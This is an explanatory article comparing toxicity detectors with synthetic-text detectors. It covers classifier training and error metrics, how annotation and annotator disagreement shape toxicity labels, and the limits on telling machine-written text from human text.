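# Toxic language detectors and synthetic-text detectors: what each is trained to tell apart

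## Two detection tasks and the classifiers behind them

A toxicity detector is software that scores a text for toxic, offensive or hateful language. A synthetic-text detector scores how likely it is that a language model wrote the text. A language model is a program trained to predict the next word, which lets it write whole texts. Most detectors of both kinds are classifiers, programs that learn from examples to sort texts into classes.

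Suppose someone posts this comment under a local news story about bus fares: "Only an idiot would vote for this council again." A toxicity detector estimates whether people would find the comment rude or abusive. Many would find it mildly so, and the detector might return a score of about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. A synthetic-text detector estimates who or what wrote the comment, and nine words give it very little evidence. Neither result determines the other, because an angry resident or a chatbot told to imitate one could have written the same insult.

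### From labelled examples to a flag

The two kinds of detector answer different questions, but both are usually built with supervised classification, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe as the most common method of sorting text.

Both kinds of detector are trained on texts already labelled with the correct answer. For toxicity, people supply the labels. Perspective API, a toxicity scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, was trained on hundreds of thousands of comments labelled by human reviewers, according to *When computers learn to swear*, Google's launch post from February 2017. Labelling data for synthetic-text detection takes almost no effort, because the developer collects text that people wrote, has a language model write more, and marks each item by its source.

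Next, the program turns each text into features, which are measurable properties expressed as numbers. In older systems, a designer picks the features, such as how many words in the text appear on a list of insults. Neural networks learn their own features during training, in the form of long rows of unnamed numbers.

The features then have to become a single score. Logistic regression, the simplest classifier in wide use, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant called the bias. The sum, z, can be any number, so a last function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

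score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A toy toxicity detector has two features. The count of insults has a weight of 2.5, and the count of exclamation marks has a weight of 0.8. The bias is −1.5. The comment about the council has one insult and no exclamation marks, so z is 1.0 and the score is 0.73. A neural classifier commonly ends with the same step, applied to the features it has learned.

The weights come from training, which compares each score with the label and computes a penalty, the log loss:

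loss = −ln(score) if the label is 1, and −ln(1 − score) if the label is 0

A score of 0.73 gives a loss of 0.31 if the reviewers labelled the comment toxic and 1.31 if they labelled it harmless. Confident mistakes give a much larger loss, such as 4.6 for a score of 0.99 on a harmless comment. Training goes through the examples many times, adjusting the weights in small steps that lower the loss.

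Jurafsky and Martin work through one such adjustment. Their classifier separates favourable reviews from unfavourable ones using two features, the numbers of positive and negative words. Both weights start at zero, so the first score is 0.5. The first training example is a favourable review with three positive words and two negative ones. Each weight moves by the error (0.5) times the feature's value times a small step size (0.1). The weight for positive words rises to 0.15, as it should, but the weight for negative words also rises, to 0.10, so for the moment the classifier counts negative words as evidence of a good review. Jurafsky and Martin expect later unfavourable reviews full of negative words to push that weight below zero. This correction has to come from the data, because the formula contains only a label, a score and some feature values, with no definition of a good review.

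A classifier trained to label text "toxic" or "machine-written" learns any cue that predicts the label in its training examples, whatever the label is called. A feature that happens to occur in only one class gets a very high weight. The standard remedy is a penalty on large weights, which shrinks such a weight whether the cue is accidental or meaningful. If none of the machine-written texts in a training set happened to contain typing errors, the classifier would treat clean spelling as evidence of a machine, and its weights would be the same if the label were "proofread".

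To turn a score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the detector flags a text. The usual textbook starting point is 0.5, but an operator who worries more about false alarms than misses will set it higher.

### Counting the errors

The common measures of a detector's quality are all calculated from counts. Suppose a toxicity detector scores 100 comments, of which people have judged 20 toxic and 80 not toxic. The invented counts below show how the scores are distributed.

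| Score | Toxic comments | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 3 | 16 |
| 0 to 0.25 | 1 | 56 |
| All | 20 | 80 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags 24 comments, 16 of them toxic. Precision is the share of flagged texts that belong to the target class, here 16 out of 24, or 67%. Recall is the share of the target class that the detector flags, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of texts outside the target class that the detector flags, here 8 out of 80, or 10%. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong, which divides the same 8 mistakes by the 24 flagged comments and comes to a third.

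Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for another. At 0.75 the detector flags only 12 comments. Precision rises to 83% and the false positive rate drops to 2.5%, but recall falls to 50%.

Accuracy, the share of all texts that the detector gets right, can be very misleading. The detector here is 88% accurate at the 0.5 threshold, but a program that never flagged anything would be 80% accurate. Jurafsky and Martin give a more extreme example, in which 100 of a million tweets are about a certain company's pies. A classifier that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but finds none of the 100.

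Another measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), doesn't require a threshold. Google's *Classification*, a teaching page on machine learning, defines it as the probability that a random text from the target class scores higher than a random text from the other class. The table allows 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. The toxic comment is in a higher band than the other comment in 1,380 pairs, a lower band in 60, and the same band in 160. Counting each tie as half gives 1,460 out of 1,600, an AUROC of about 0.91. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is useful for comparing two detectors on the same texts, but it doesn't tell an operator how many false flags to expect, because that depends on the threshold.

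All of this arithmetic carries over to a synthetic-text detector once the columns read "machine-written" and "human-written".

### How the two tasks developed

The simplest toxicity detector is a list of forbidden words. It misses every insult that is not on the list, and it flags readers who quote a slur to object to it. Handwritten rules can fix some of these errors, but they break easily as language changes, and it is hard for people to foresee how words combine. Statistical models automated part of this work by counting single words and short runs of words, called n-grams, and learning from labelled comments how much weight to give each.

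Perspective brought the learned approach to many websites. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) place its launch amid a surge of online harassment and new legal pressure, including a German law passed that year that required platforms to remove clearly illegal content. Nieman Lab reported at the time that Jigsaw had tested the service with the New York Times, the Guardian, the Economist and Wikipedia. Jigsaw called a comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive others out of the conversation. Researchers have since disputed this definition.

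The underlying models have changed several times. After Google released BERT in 2018, many developers switched to fine-tuned encoders, networks that learn general patterns of language from large amounts of text and are then trained further on labelled comments. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) presented Jigsaw's new model for Perspective, a single multilingual network that processes characters instead of a fixed vocabulary of word pieces. More recently, developers have turned to prompted detectors, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, which are general language models that receive a written policy along with the text to classify.

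Synthetic-text detection has a separate origin. Researchers had studied the output of older text generators, such as Markov chains, but the field took its present shape in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. OpenAI held back the largest version for nine months for fear of abuse (Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor, 2022, *Machine Generated Text*). The delay had little effect, because within four months of GPT-2's release another group had published Grover, a model of the same size designed both to write fake news and to detect it. Training Grover took two weeks and cost about $25,000 (Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2020, *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text*). The fear had some basis, since one project sent GPT-2 text to a US government website for public comments until half of all the comments there were machine-written.

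One of the first synthetic-text detectors was a logistic regression classifier trained to tell web pages from GPT-2's output. Its features were single words and word pairs, weighted so that those rare in the collection counted for more. An n-gram toxicity detector is built the same way but trained on different labels.

Larger versions of GPT-2 were harder to detect than smaller ones. Text was easier to detect when the generator (the model that writes the text) picked each next word from a fixed number of the most probable candidates. Jawahar and colleagues attribute the easier detection to the excess of common words that this method tends to produce. The detector had therefore partly learned to recognize the effects of a setting that anyone running the generator can change.

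Synthetic-text detection soon adopted fine-tuned encoders as well. The early concerns were fake reviews, phishing and disinformation. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, anyone with a web browser could generate an essay, and checking student work became a common use for detectors.

### Who uses the detectors, and the end of Perspective

Publishers and platforms use toxicity detectors to sort comments, to warn the people who write them and sometimes to punish them. When Perspective launched, a New York Times team was reviewing an average of 11,000 comments a day, and the Times could allow comments on only about 10% of its articles. It then built a tool on Perspective's scores that let moderators work faster. It isn't quite clear how much this helped, because Jigsaw's own accounts differ. According to Jigsaw's *Case Studies*, the Times tripled the number of articles with comments, but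 a Times editor put the increase at about a third in a Jigsaw press release (2021).

The same release describes more direct uses. Coral, a commenting system then owned by Vox Media, warned people before they posted that their comment might seem toxic, and in a controlled study 40% of users changed the wording. FACEIT, a gaming platform, issued warnings and bans based on the score, with appeal to a human moderator, and reported 20% fewer toxic messages. These figures come from a vendor and its customers, and a fall in detected toxicity may also mean that some players have learned which wording avoids detection. By February 2021, Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day.

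AI developers became a second group of users. Jigsaw's engineering lead told Tech Brew (*How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, 2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all used Perspective to evaluate what their models write and to remove harmful text from training data. Academic researchers were a third group. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study the service and sorted 223 of them by purpose: 83 tested Perspective itself, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to measure online discussion and 29 to filter training data. Perspective attracted these users because it was free, answered in about a tenth of a second and covered 18 languages.

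Hartmann and colleagues see a problem with this popularity. A developer who uses Perspective both to filter the training data and then to grade the finished model cannot notice what the filter wrongly removed, because the grading repeats the error. That seems right, and it would apply to any detector used in both roles.

Schools and universities use synthetic-text detectors to check student essays, and some journals and conferences use them to check submitted papers or peer reviews. The text in these cases usually has a named author, unlike the anonymous comments that moderators review. AI developers can also use these detectors to keep machine-written text out of training data.

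Perspective shuts down on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw explains that AI has advanced and that "there is now less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area". Jigsaw offers users no direct help with moving to another service. They can choose among OpenAI's free moderation service, the prompted detectors and several open classifiers, of which Detoxify is the most used. Detoxify was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so Jigsaw's idea of toxicity will remain in use after Perspective closes. For older research that relied on Perspective's scores, Hartmann and colleagues have saved its output for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets.

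## What counts as toxic language

A toxicity detector learns from the judgments of annotators, the people who label its training texts, so what it measures depends on the question they answered. They may give one answer when asked whether a comment is hateful and another when asked whether it would drive readers away.

### Overlapping terms

Hate speech is the narrowest of the common terms. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines it as communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about people because of who they are, such as their religion, ethnicity or gender. The definition excludes remarks about states, public officials, religious leaders and religious doctrines, so it covers demeaning believers but not mocking their beliefs. It has no legal force, and international human rights law prohibits only incitement to discrimination, hostility or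 violence, which is a narrower category.

Offensive language is rude, insulting or profane, whether or not it targets a group. Researchers use "abusive language" more loosely, usually for attacks on a person or group, including threats and harassment. Toxic language is the broadest label. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude or unreasonable and likely to drive people away, so its definition depends partly on how readers react.

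The invented comments below show where the terms separate.

| Comment | Offensive | Abusive | Toxic (Jigsaw) | Hate speech (UN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My foot fucking hurts." | To some readers | No | Unlikely | No |
| "Shut up, you idiot." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Our ministers are all clowns." | Mildly | Debatable | Probably | No |
| "People of that faith shouldn't be allowed to teach." | In meaning, not in wording | Yes | Probably | Yes |

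Perspective also has separate scores for insult, profanity, threat, identity attack, severe toxicity and sexually explicit language, according to Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*. Identity attack comes closest to hate speech. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw gives each of these categories only a one-sentence definition and doesn't explain how they relate to toxicity. They also found studies that set out to measure hate speech or political incivility but used the toxicity score without mentioning the difference.

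### How a definition becomes a label

In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues wanted to separate hate speech from merely offensive language, because earlier datasets had tended to mix the two. They defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that the writer intends as derogatory, humiliating or insulting to its members. The UN definition doesn't mention intention, so a thoughtless slur fits it more easily than it fits theirs.

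Hate speech is so rare that annotators would find very little of it in randomly chosen tweets. Davidson and colleagues therefore began with a list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech, compiled by the website Hatebase. They searched Twitter for these terms and found 33,458 users, whose timelines contained 85.4 million tweets. They then drew a random sample of about 25,000 tweets from these timelines, each containing a listed term.

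Workers on the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower then labeled each tweet as hate speech, offensive language or neither. They received the definition with a paragraph of explanation and a warning that an offensive word did not by itself make a tweet hate speech. At least three workers judged each tweet, and the majority decided its label. Davidson and colleagues dropped the tweets without a majority, which left 24,802.

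| Label | Majority chose it | All workers chose it | Unanimous share of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 5% | 1.3% | about a quarter |
| Offensive language | 76% | 53% | about 70% |
| Neither | 16.6% | 11.8% | about 71% |

CrowdFlower reported 92% agreement among the workers. That figure mostly reflects agreement on the other two classes, because hate speech made up so little of the sample. When a majority of workers labeled an item hate speech, at least one usually disagreed.

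The keyword search used Hatebase's list, which included words such as "charlie" and "bird" and so brought in many harmless tweets. The search also missed hateful tweets that contained no listed term. Davidson and colleagues recommended that later researchers look for hateful examples without relying on keywords.

The workers' own views also affected their labels. They tended to treat racist and homophobic words as hateful but sexist ones as only offensive, although gender is on the UN's list. They also made plain mistakes, such as labelling as hate speech a tweet that called for a boycott of the "Redskins" name because it was racist. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the workers skimmed the tweet and reacted to the slur. They then trained their classifier on only the majority decisions, so a 2–1 vote counted as much as a unanimous one.

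### "And" or "or"

Jigsaw's published definition of toxicity did not match its labelling instructions. Under the definition, a toxic comment is both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave. Hartmann and colleagues found that under the labelling instructions, either condition was enough.

The difference can be large. If 30 of 100 comments are rude, 15 are likely to drive people away, and 10 are both, then 10 are toxic under the published definition and 35 under the annotation scheme. Of the extra 25, 20 are rude but unlikely to drive people away.

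The second condition, that a comment is likely to make people leave, is doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, and a study in which toxic conversations on Twitter had larger and deeper reply threads than others. Some people stay to argue, so an annotator who applies the definition strictly has to guess how strangers will react.

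A model trained on labels like these learns to predict how a particular pool of annotators, following particular instructions and usually seeing only the comment, would vote. Jigsaw largely acknowledged this when it released a set of comments with the individual votes of almost 9,000 raters. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, the aim was to predict the probability that an individual would find a comment toxic, so a comment that 7 of 10 raters found toxic would count as 70% likely to be toxic. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scores do not correspond to the share of annotators who agree, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of them would find the comment toxic. They also report that Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a test set with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments.

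### When the text is not enough

Some comments are impossible to judge without knowing who is speaking and to whom. Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur, using it among themselves as a neutral or friendly word. Davidson and colleagues mention African Americans who use a form of the N-word in everyday conversation online. The same words could be an attack if they came from someone outside the group. Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026), in *Explain the Flag*, built a hate speech detector for English, French and Greek and tested it on tweets without any information about their authors. They argue that tone, target and phrasing are often enough to recognize reclaimed use. That may be true of longer posts, but a three-word tweet contains few such clues.

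Quotations raise a similar problem. Davidson and colleagues found tweets that seemed to insult women but turned out to be lines from rap songs. Even a reader who recognizes the song has to know why the person quoted it, since people can quote hateful words with approval. Liartis and colleagues instruct their system to treat quotations as not hateful. This protects people who quote abuse to report it, but abusers can exploit the rule by presenting their own insults as quotations.

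Counterspeech, a reply that opposes a hateful remark, often sounds as harsh as the remark itself. For *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), annotators labelled Reddit comments within their original threads. In one thread about Ukrainian refugees at a Pride parade in Warsaw, a user asked why the refugees thought it was okay to protest in a country that wasn't theirs. Another user asked in reply whether a guest who saw a rape in someone's home should keep quiet because it wasn't the guest's house. The reply looks like a grotesque accusation on its own, but in the thread it is an argument about when outsiders may object, and the annotators labelled it counterspeech.

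The earlier comments help, but annotators can still disagree. Schouten and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. For counterspeech, it averaged only 0.19 across six languages.

Under Jigsaw's definition, whether an insult between friends counts as toxic depends on their relationship, because a friend who laughs at it isn't going to leave the discussion. Liartis and colleagues discuss a Greek word that can mean "sister" or "nun" but is also a slur for gay men, roughly "sissy". They count "don't be such a sissy" as derogatory even when said to a friend, because it perpetuates a stereotype. Whether the remark counts as toxic therefore depends more on the definition chosen than on anything about the two friends.

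A hateful claim may contain no rude words. Liartis and colleagues give the example of a demand to jail a man as a terrorist because he is a Muslim. A reader recognizes this as hateful by knowing the stereotype and that it is false. Schouten and colleagues build this kind of knowledge into their labelling scheme, where a claim that one group is superior, such as "white people invented civilization", counts as toxic only if an expert would disbelieve it.

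### Disagreement as a ceiling

In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments. Even when they all agreed that a comment was toxic, they disagreed about the type, such as whether it was a threat or an insult.

Disagreement among annotators limits how often any classifier can agree with them. Suppose 6 of 10 annotators call a comment toxic. A classifier that labels it toxic agrees with a randomly chosen annotator 60% of the time, and one that labels it not toxic agrees 40% of the time. Choosing a label at random gives a rate between the two, so no classifier can exceed 60% on this comment. If a share p of the annotators call a comment toxic, the maximum agreement is the larger of p and 1 − p, and the maximum for a dataset is the average of these values over its comments.

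Part of the disagreement is carelessness, because people sometimes contradict themselves. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, estimated how often, using 100,696 annotations in Jigsaw's data from people who had rated the same comment more than once. On comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, two answers from the same person differed 29.1% of the time. If f is the chance that someone gives an answer other than their usual one, two answers differ when exactly one of them is a slip:

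2f(1 − f) = 0.291, so f ≈ 0.18

The 6-to-4 vote therefore mixes settled opinions with slips. If q is the share of people whose usual answer is "toxic", then:

q(1 − f) + (1 − q)f = 0.6, so q ≈ 0.65

After this correction, the ceiling on the comment rises from 60% to about 65%, which is still low.

Gordon and colleagues then imagined a classifier that always returns the majority label. Its AUROC on the Jigsaw data is 1 when measured against majority labels, but 0.73 when measured against the settled opinions of individual annotators. Its recall against those opinions is 0.49, because about half of all individual "toxic" opinions concerned comments that the majority considered acceptable. The AUROC of a real model with a popular design from Jigsaw's competition fell from 0.97 to 0.73, which left it almost no room to improve by this measure. For comparison, they tried the same test on a task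 where people mostly agree, choosing which meaning of a word a sentence uses, and the majority-label classifier kept an accuracy of 99.7%. The exact ceiling for the Jigsaw data is uncertain, since estimating the slips another way gave an AUROC of 0.81.

### Who the annotators are

Whether a post is voted toxic also depends on who rates it. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found these five posts, with a correlation of −0.57, which corresponds to about a third of the variation in the ratings. The ratings also had a correlation of −0.44 with conservative politics and +0.53 with the belief that hate speech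 does harm. Race made a smaller difference. Black participants rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white participants 3.59.

More conservative participants gave higher toxicity ratings to posts in African American English and to posts with swear words, so they were not uniformly more lenient. Adjusting for each annotator's overall strictness would therefore not remove the difference.

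Fifteen posts is a very small sample, but a second study by Sap and colleagues, with 571 posts and 173 annotators, also found that people who scored higher for racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive. Perspective's scores for anti-Black language were closer to the ratings of people who scored high for these beliefs. Google researchers have also studied the question in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022). The Perspective API site lists research showing that raters' identity has a statistically significant effect on how they label comments about identity.

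Majority voting makes the composition of the annotator pool more important. About 13% of the participants in the 15-post study were Black. If a developer picked three annotators at random from a similar pool, Black annotators would be the majority less than 5% of the time, so when opinion divides by race, the label will almost always follow the larger group.

### Stricter guidelines or a record of the spread

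Developers can try to reduce disagreement among annotators by writing down one view of what counts as hateful and having annotators apply it whether or not they share it. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls this the prescriptive approach. In the descriptive approach, developers ask annotators for their own opinions and keep all of them.

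Röttger and colleagues compared labelling by personal opinion with labelling by detailed guidelines, using 60 annotators divided at random into three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 tweets from the dataset of Davidson and colleagues as hateful or not. The first group gave their personal opinions and reached a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.20. Their raw agreement was 74%, but most answers fell in one class, so chance alone would have produced about 67%. The second group followed detailed guidelines and reached a kappa of 0.78. The third group received only a short definition of hate speech, and their kappa was 0.15, no better than the first group's.

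The third group's result matters for older datasets because the workers who labelled tweets for Davidson and colleagues had a definition and a paragraph of explanation, which is closer to the short definition than to the detailed guidelines. Röttger and colleagues argue that datasets like this are neither a proper survey of opinion nor a consistent application of one rule.

Detailed guidelines suit a platform that already has a content policy to enforce. They also state the chosen view of what is toxic explicitly, so other people can dispute it. But high agreement among annotators shows only that they applied the same rules, and people the developer never consulted may think those rules are wrong. No guidelines cover every case, so annotators still have to use their own judgment in some cases.

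Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) argue for keeping annotators' disagreement in the data, an approach they call perspectivism. A developer can train a model on the full distribution of votes, known as a soft label, or train it to predict each annotator's label separately. The way models are tested also has to change. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes competitions that score models by the Manhattan distance between predicted and actual votes. If annotators split 60–40 and the model predicts 70–30, the distance is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

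This approach requires more annotators for each comment. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds. Pachinger, Planitzer and colleagues (2025) relabelled 1,983 comments from a Jigsaw competition and found that five annotations per comment were enough to distinguish more finely between real disagreement and error. The two figures are compatible because five people can be enough to show that a comment is contested, but too few to show how opinion divides in the population.

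It is also hard to know which disagreements to keep. Schouten and colleagues' annotators rechecked 47 of their English comments. After correcting their errors and setting aside answers that were different but equally right, they agreed at least 72% of the time on each question about a comment's meaning. Most remaining differences came from readings they considered defensible. However, they were judging their own work and may have been generous.

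Gordon and colleagues point out that even if a model predicts how people's judgments of a comment vary, the platform must still leave the comment up or take it down. If the model correctly predicts a 60–40 split, 40% of people will still be unhappy with the decision. The prediction is more useful if the platform uses it to send contested comments to a human moderator.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, tested whether a classifier improves when it is trained on all the annotators' votes instead of only the majority label. They used HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators sort posts into hateful, offensive and normal, and found that 42.6% of all disagreement was between hateful and offensive. A model trained on majority votes was about 80% accurate on posts where annotators agreed and 58% on posts where they disagreed. A model trained on soft labels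 had the same 22-point drop, and a model that predicted each annotator's label separately had a 28-point drop. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem has to be fixed before training, in the design of the annotation.

Their accuracy figures don't quite prove this, because the correct answer for a disputed post was still the majority vote. Another panel might have reversed that vote, and a model that predicted the split scored no higher for doing so. The difference in confidence is stronger evidence. When the majority-vote model was wrong about a post on the line between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was 0.71, compared with 0.50 for the model that predicted each annotator's label. A moderator who saw only the higher number would have little reason to suspect that the annotators had disagreed.

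## What counts as machine-written text, and how far the text alone can show it

People can disagree about whether a comment is toxic, but whether a language model wrote it is a matter of fact. The label "machine-written" describes a text's provenance, meaning how it came to exist. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) points to W3C PROV, a general standard for recording provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. For a school essay, the entities would include prompts and drafts, the activities would be writing and revising, and the agents would be the student and the model.

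Researchers who build a dataset can label each text as human-written or machine-written without paying annotators, because they chose or generated it themselves. Someone who later finds the same text on a web page has no record of its origin. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes a writing tool that showed a model's suggestions in grey until the writer accepted them. The accepted words then looked like the rest of the draft, and only the tool's logs still recorded which words the model had suggested.

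Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, contrasts detecting machine-written text with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator questions an unseen respondent and decides whether it is a machine. The interrogator can ask another question when an answer is ambiguous, but a detector has only the finished text and whatever evidence remains in it of how it was written.

The missing history also makes it hard to check detectors on recent writing. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, 2026) ran two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on published research abstracts. Neither flagged any abstract from 2013–2015, but Pangram flagged 14.9% of those from 2023–2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Some of these flags may be mistakes and others correct, since the later authors could have used a language model. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (*The uneven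 rise of AI-generated web content*, 2026) had the same difficulty when they estimated that about 24% of web pages contained machine-generated or machine-edited text in August 2026. They treated the detectors' output as an imperfect measurement and used pages from before 2022 to estimate how often the detectors were wrong about human text.

### When a person and a model share the work

In August 2026, Pangram rated a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as 100% AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI". The newspaper's opinion editor defended the piece, saying it reflected his original argument. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) recount the episode in *IdeaLens* and distinguish prose provenance (who wrote the words) from idea provenance (who decided what to say). Pangram's rating concerns the first and the editor's defence concerns the second,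 so both could be right.

Other kinds of shared work are just as hard to label. If a model polishes a person's draft, the label depends on how much editing makes a text the model's. If a person rewrites a model's draft, the text may keep the model's plan but little of its wording. A machine translation expresses the author's claims in words chosen by a program. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) excluded all non-English documents from the false-positive test in *Frontier models need only one text* because they suspected that some involved machine translation.

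Benchmarks and detectors label these cases differently. Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026) built OpAI-Bench, a benchmark in which models edit human documents in eight steps, from 15% of the sentences to all of them. They label a document AI-involved from the first step, and they label every word in an edited sentence as AI, including words the model didn't change. Desai and colleagues found that the lightest version changes a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only once the editing passes a certain threshold, so Desai and colleagues did not score it on model-edited human text, because it would have lost points for following its own definition.

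Some newer detectors replace the yes-or-no label with a scale. EditLens, an open detector, scores how heavily a model has edited a text. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) classifies texts with EditLens scores below 0.16 as human, above 0.63 as AI-generated, and in between as edited. *MixDetect* (2026) is designed to locate edits word by word, because one score for a whole text doesn't show which parts the model changed. A scale suits mixed text better than a yes-or-no label, but someone still has to decide which scores mean a student has broken the rules.

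### Flag rates on edited text

Karr and colleagues asked a model to rewrite 642 human abstracts, giving it only the abstract. Pangram flagged 64.4% of the rewritten abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80.1% of those from 2023–2025. GPTZero flagged 37.6% and 48.5% for the same periods. Karr and colleagues treat this rewriting as a stand-in for permitted help with language. It is an imperfect stand-in, because their prompt asked for improved prose with at least some changes and did not limit the model to correcting grammar.

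The 64.4% figure is a very high false positive rate if the rewritten abstracts still count as the authors' own writing. If the rewriting made them machine-written, the figure is the detector's recall, and Pangram missed more than a third of them.

Rajendhran and colleagues built IdeaLens, a detector for ideas. A language model first reduces each document to an outline, a list of points that each have a role (such as "evaluation") and a short description. For training, a model also paraphrases the outline to remove most of the original wording, so the classifier has to rely mainly on content. The classifier learns from about 840,000 outlines to predict the label that Pangram gave the full document. The table compares its flag rates with Pangram's.

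| Text | Pangram 4 | IdeaLens |
|---|---|---|
| Human essays with minor corrections by a model | 54.6% | 0.5% |
| Human essays rewritten by a model, content kept | 94.3% | 2.6% |
| Documents written by a model from a full human outline | 92.4% | 6.8% |
| Stories written by people from a model's outline | 8% | 68% |

A control classifier trained on the full text of the same documents, with the same labels, behaved much like Pangram. It flagged 86.5% of the documents in the third row and none of the stories in the fourth. Changing the input was therefore enough to change what the detector measured.

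The last row rests on only 50 stories by 17 computer scientists, and the 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 79%. The stories that IdeaLens marked as human generally added events or details not in the outline. Rajendhran and colleagues count these classifications as errors, but a person who invents part of the plot has contributed ideas, so some may be defensible. IdeaLens was also trained on Pangram's labels on the assumption that each document's words and ideas had the same source, which must sometimes be false.

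A benchmark's rule can also make a weak detector look useful. In Bsharat and colleagues' test on news articles, the open detector Fast-DetectGPT flagged 48.5% of the articles after the first round of polishing, and the benchmark counts all of these as correct detections. But the detector had flagged 47.7% of the articles before any model edited them, so the polishing made almost no difference. Once the model had edited every sentence, the rate was only 23.9%. Bsharat and colleagues also found that shortened sentences were generally harder to detect than expanded ones, even when the model had edited the same share of the text.

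### One sentence with two origins

Even when a text has a single author, the words may not show whether that author was a person or a machine. Suppose an office manager types "The meeting has moved to Thursday," and a colleague asks a chatbot for a short notice and gets the same sentence. A detector calculates its score from the text, so it flags both copies or neither, and either way it is wrong about one of them. A larger model or more training data wouldn't help, because the two copies are identical.

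A detector can make a good guess about whether a chatbot wrote a sentence, even when it can't be certain. Suppose people write the sentence in 20 of every million messages and the chatbot writes it in 60. If people and the chatbot send equally many messages, 75% of all copies come from the chatbot. The best policy is to flag every copy, which is wrong a quarter of the time. The detector could be certain only if no person could have written the text, which Schnell calls "an audacious claim" for ordinary prose.

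Detectors sometimes give identical sentences different labels. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that Pangram reclassified unchanged sentences when the text around them changed. The detector's input was the whole document, and the documents differed, so this doesn't contradict the argument. The same work describes a published article that openly quotes ChatGPT at length. Pangram rated the article 93% human, and some of the passages credited to ChatGPT were in segments it classed as human with high confidence.

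Reclaimed slurs raise a similar problem for toxicity detectors, because a detector that receives only the words has to give the same score to a friendly use and an identically worded attack. In both cases the missing information is outside the text, in the speaker's identity or the chatbot's log.

Judging whether a slur is hateful differs in two ways from judging whether a machine wrote a notice about a meeting. First, the speaker's identity changes what a slur means and how it affects the person who hears it, whereas the notice means the same thing whoever wrote it. Second, people who know everything about the speaker and the situation may still disagree about whether the slur was hateful, but a complete log of how the notice was written would settle who wrote it. For an edited essay, the log would show which words came from the model, though people could still disagree about what to call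 the result.

### Total variation distance

The argument about one sentence extends to everything that people and models write. Imagine a list of all possible texts, with the probability H(x) that a person writes text x and the probability M(x) that a model does. The total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions is half the sum of the differences:

TV = ½ Σ |M(x) − H(x)|

It is 0 if the model writes every text as often as people do, and 1 if people and the model never write the same text. If there were only three possible replies to a favour, the probabilities might be as follows.

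| Reply | Person | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks!" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| "Thank you so much!" | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| "Cheers" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The differences add up to 0.8, so TV is 0.4. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) equivalently defines TV as the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of texts. Here that set contains only "Thank you so much!", and the gap is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

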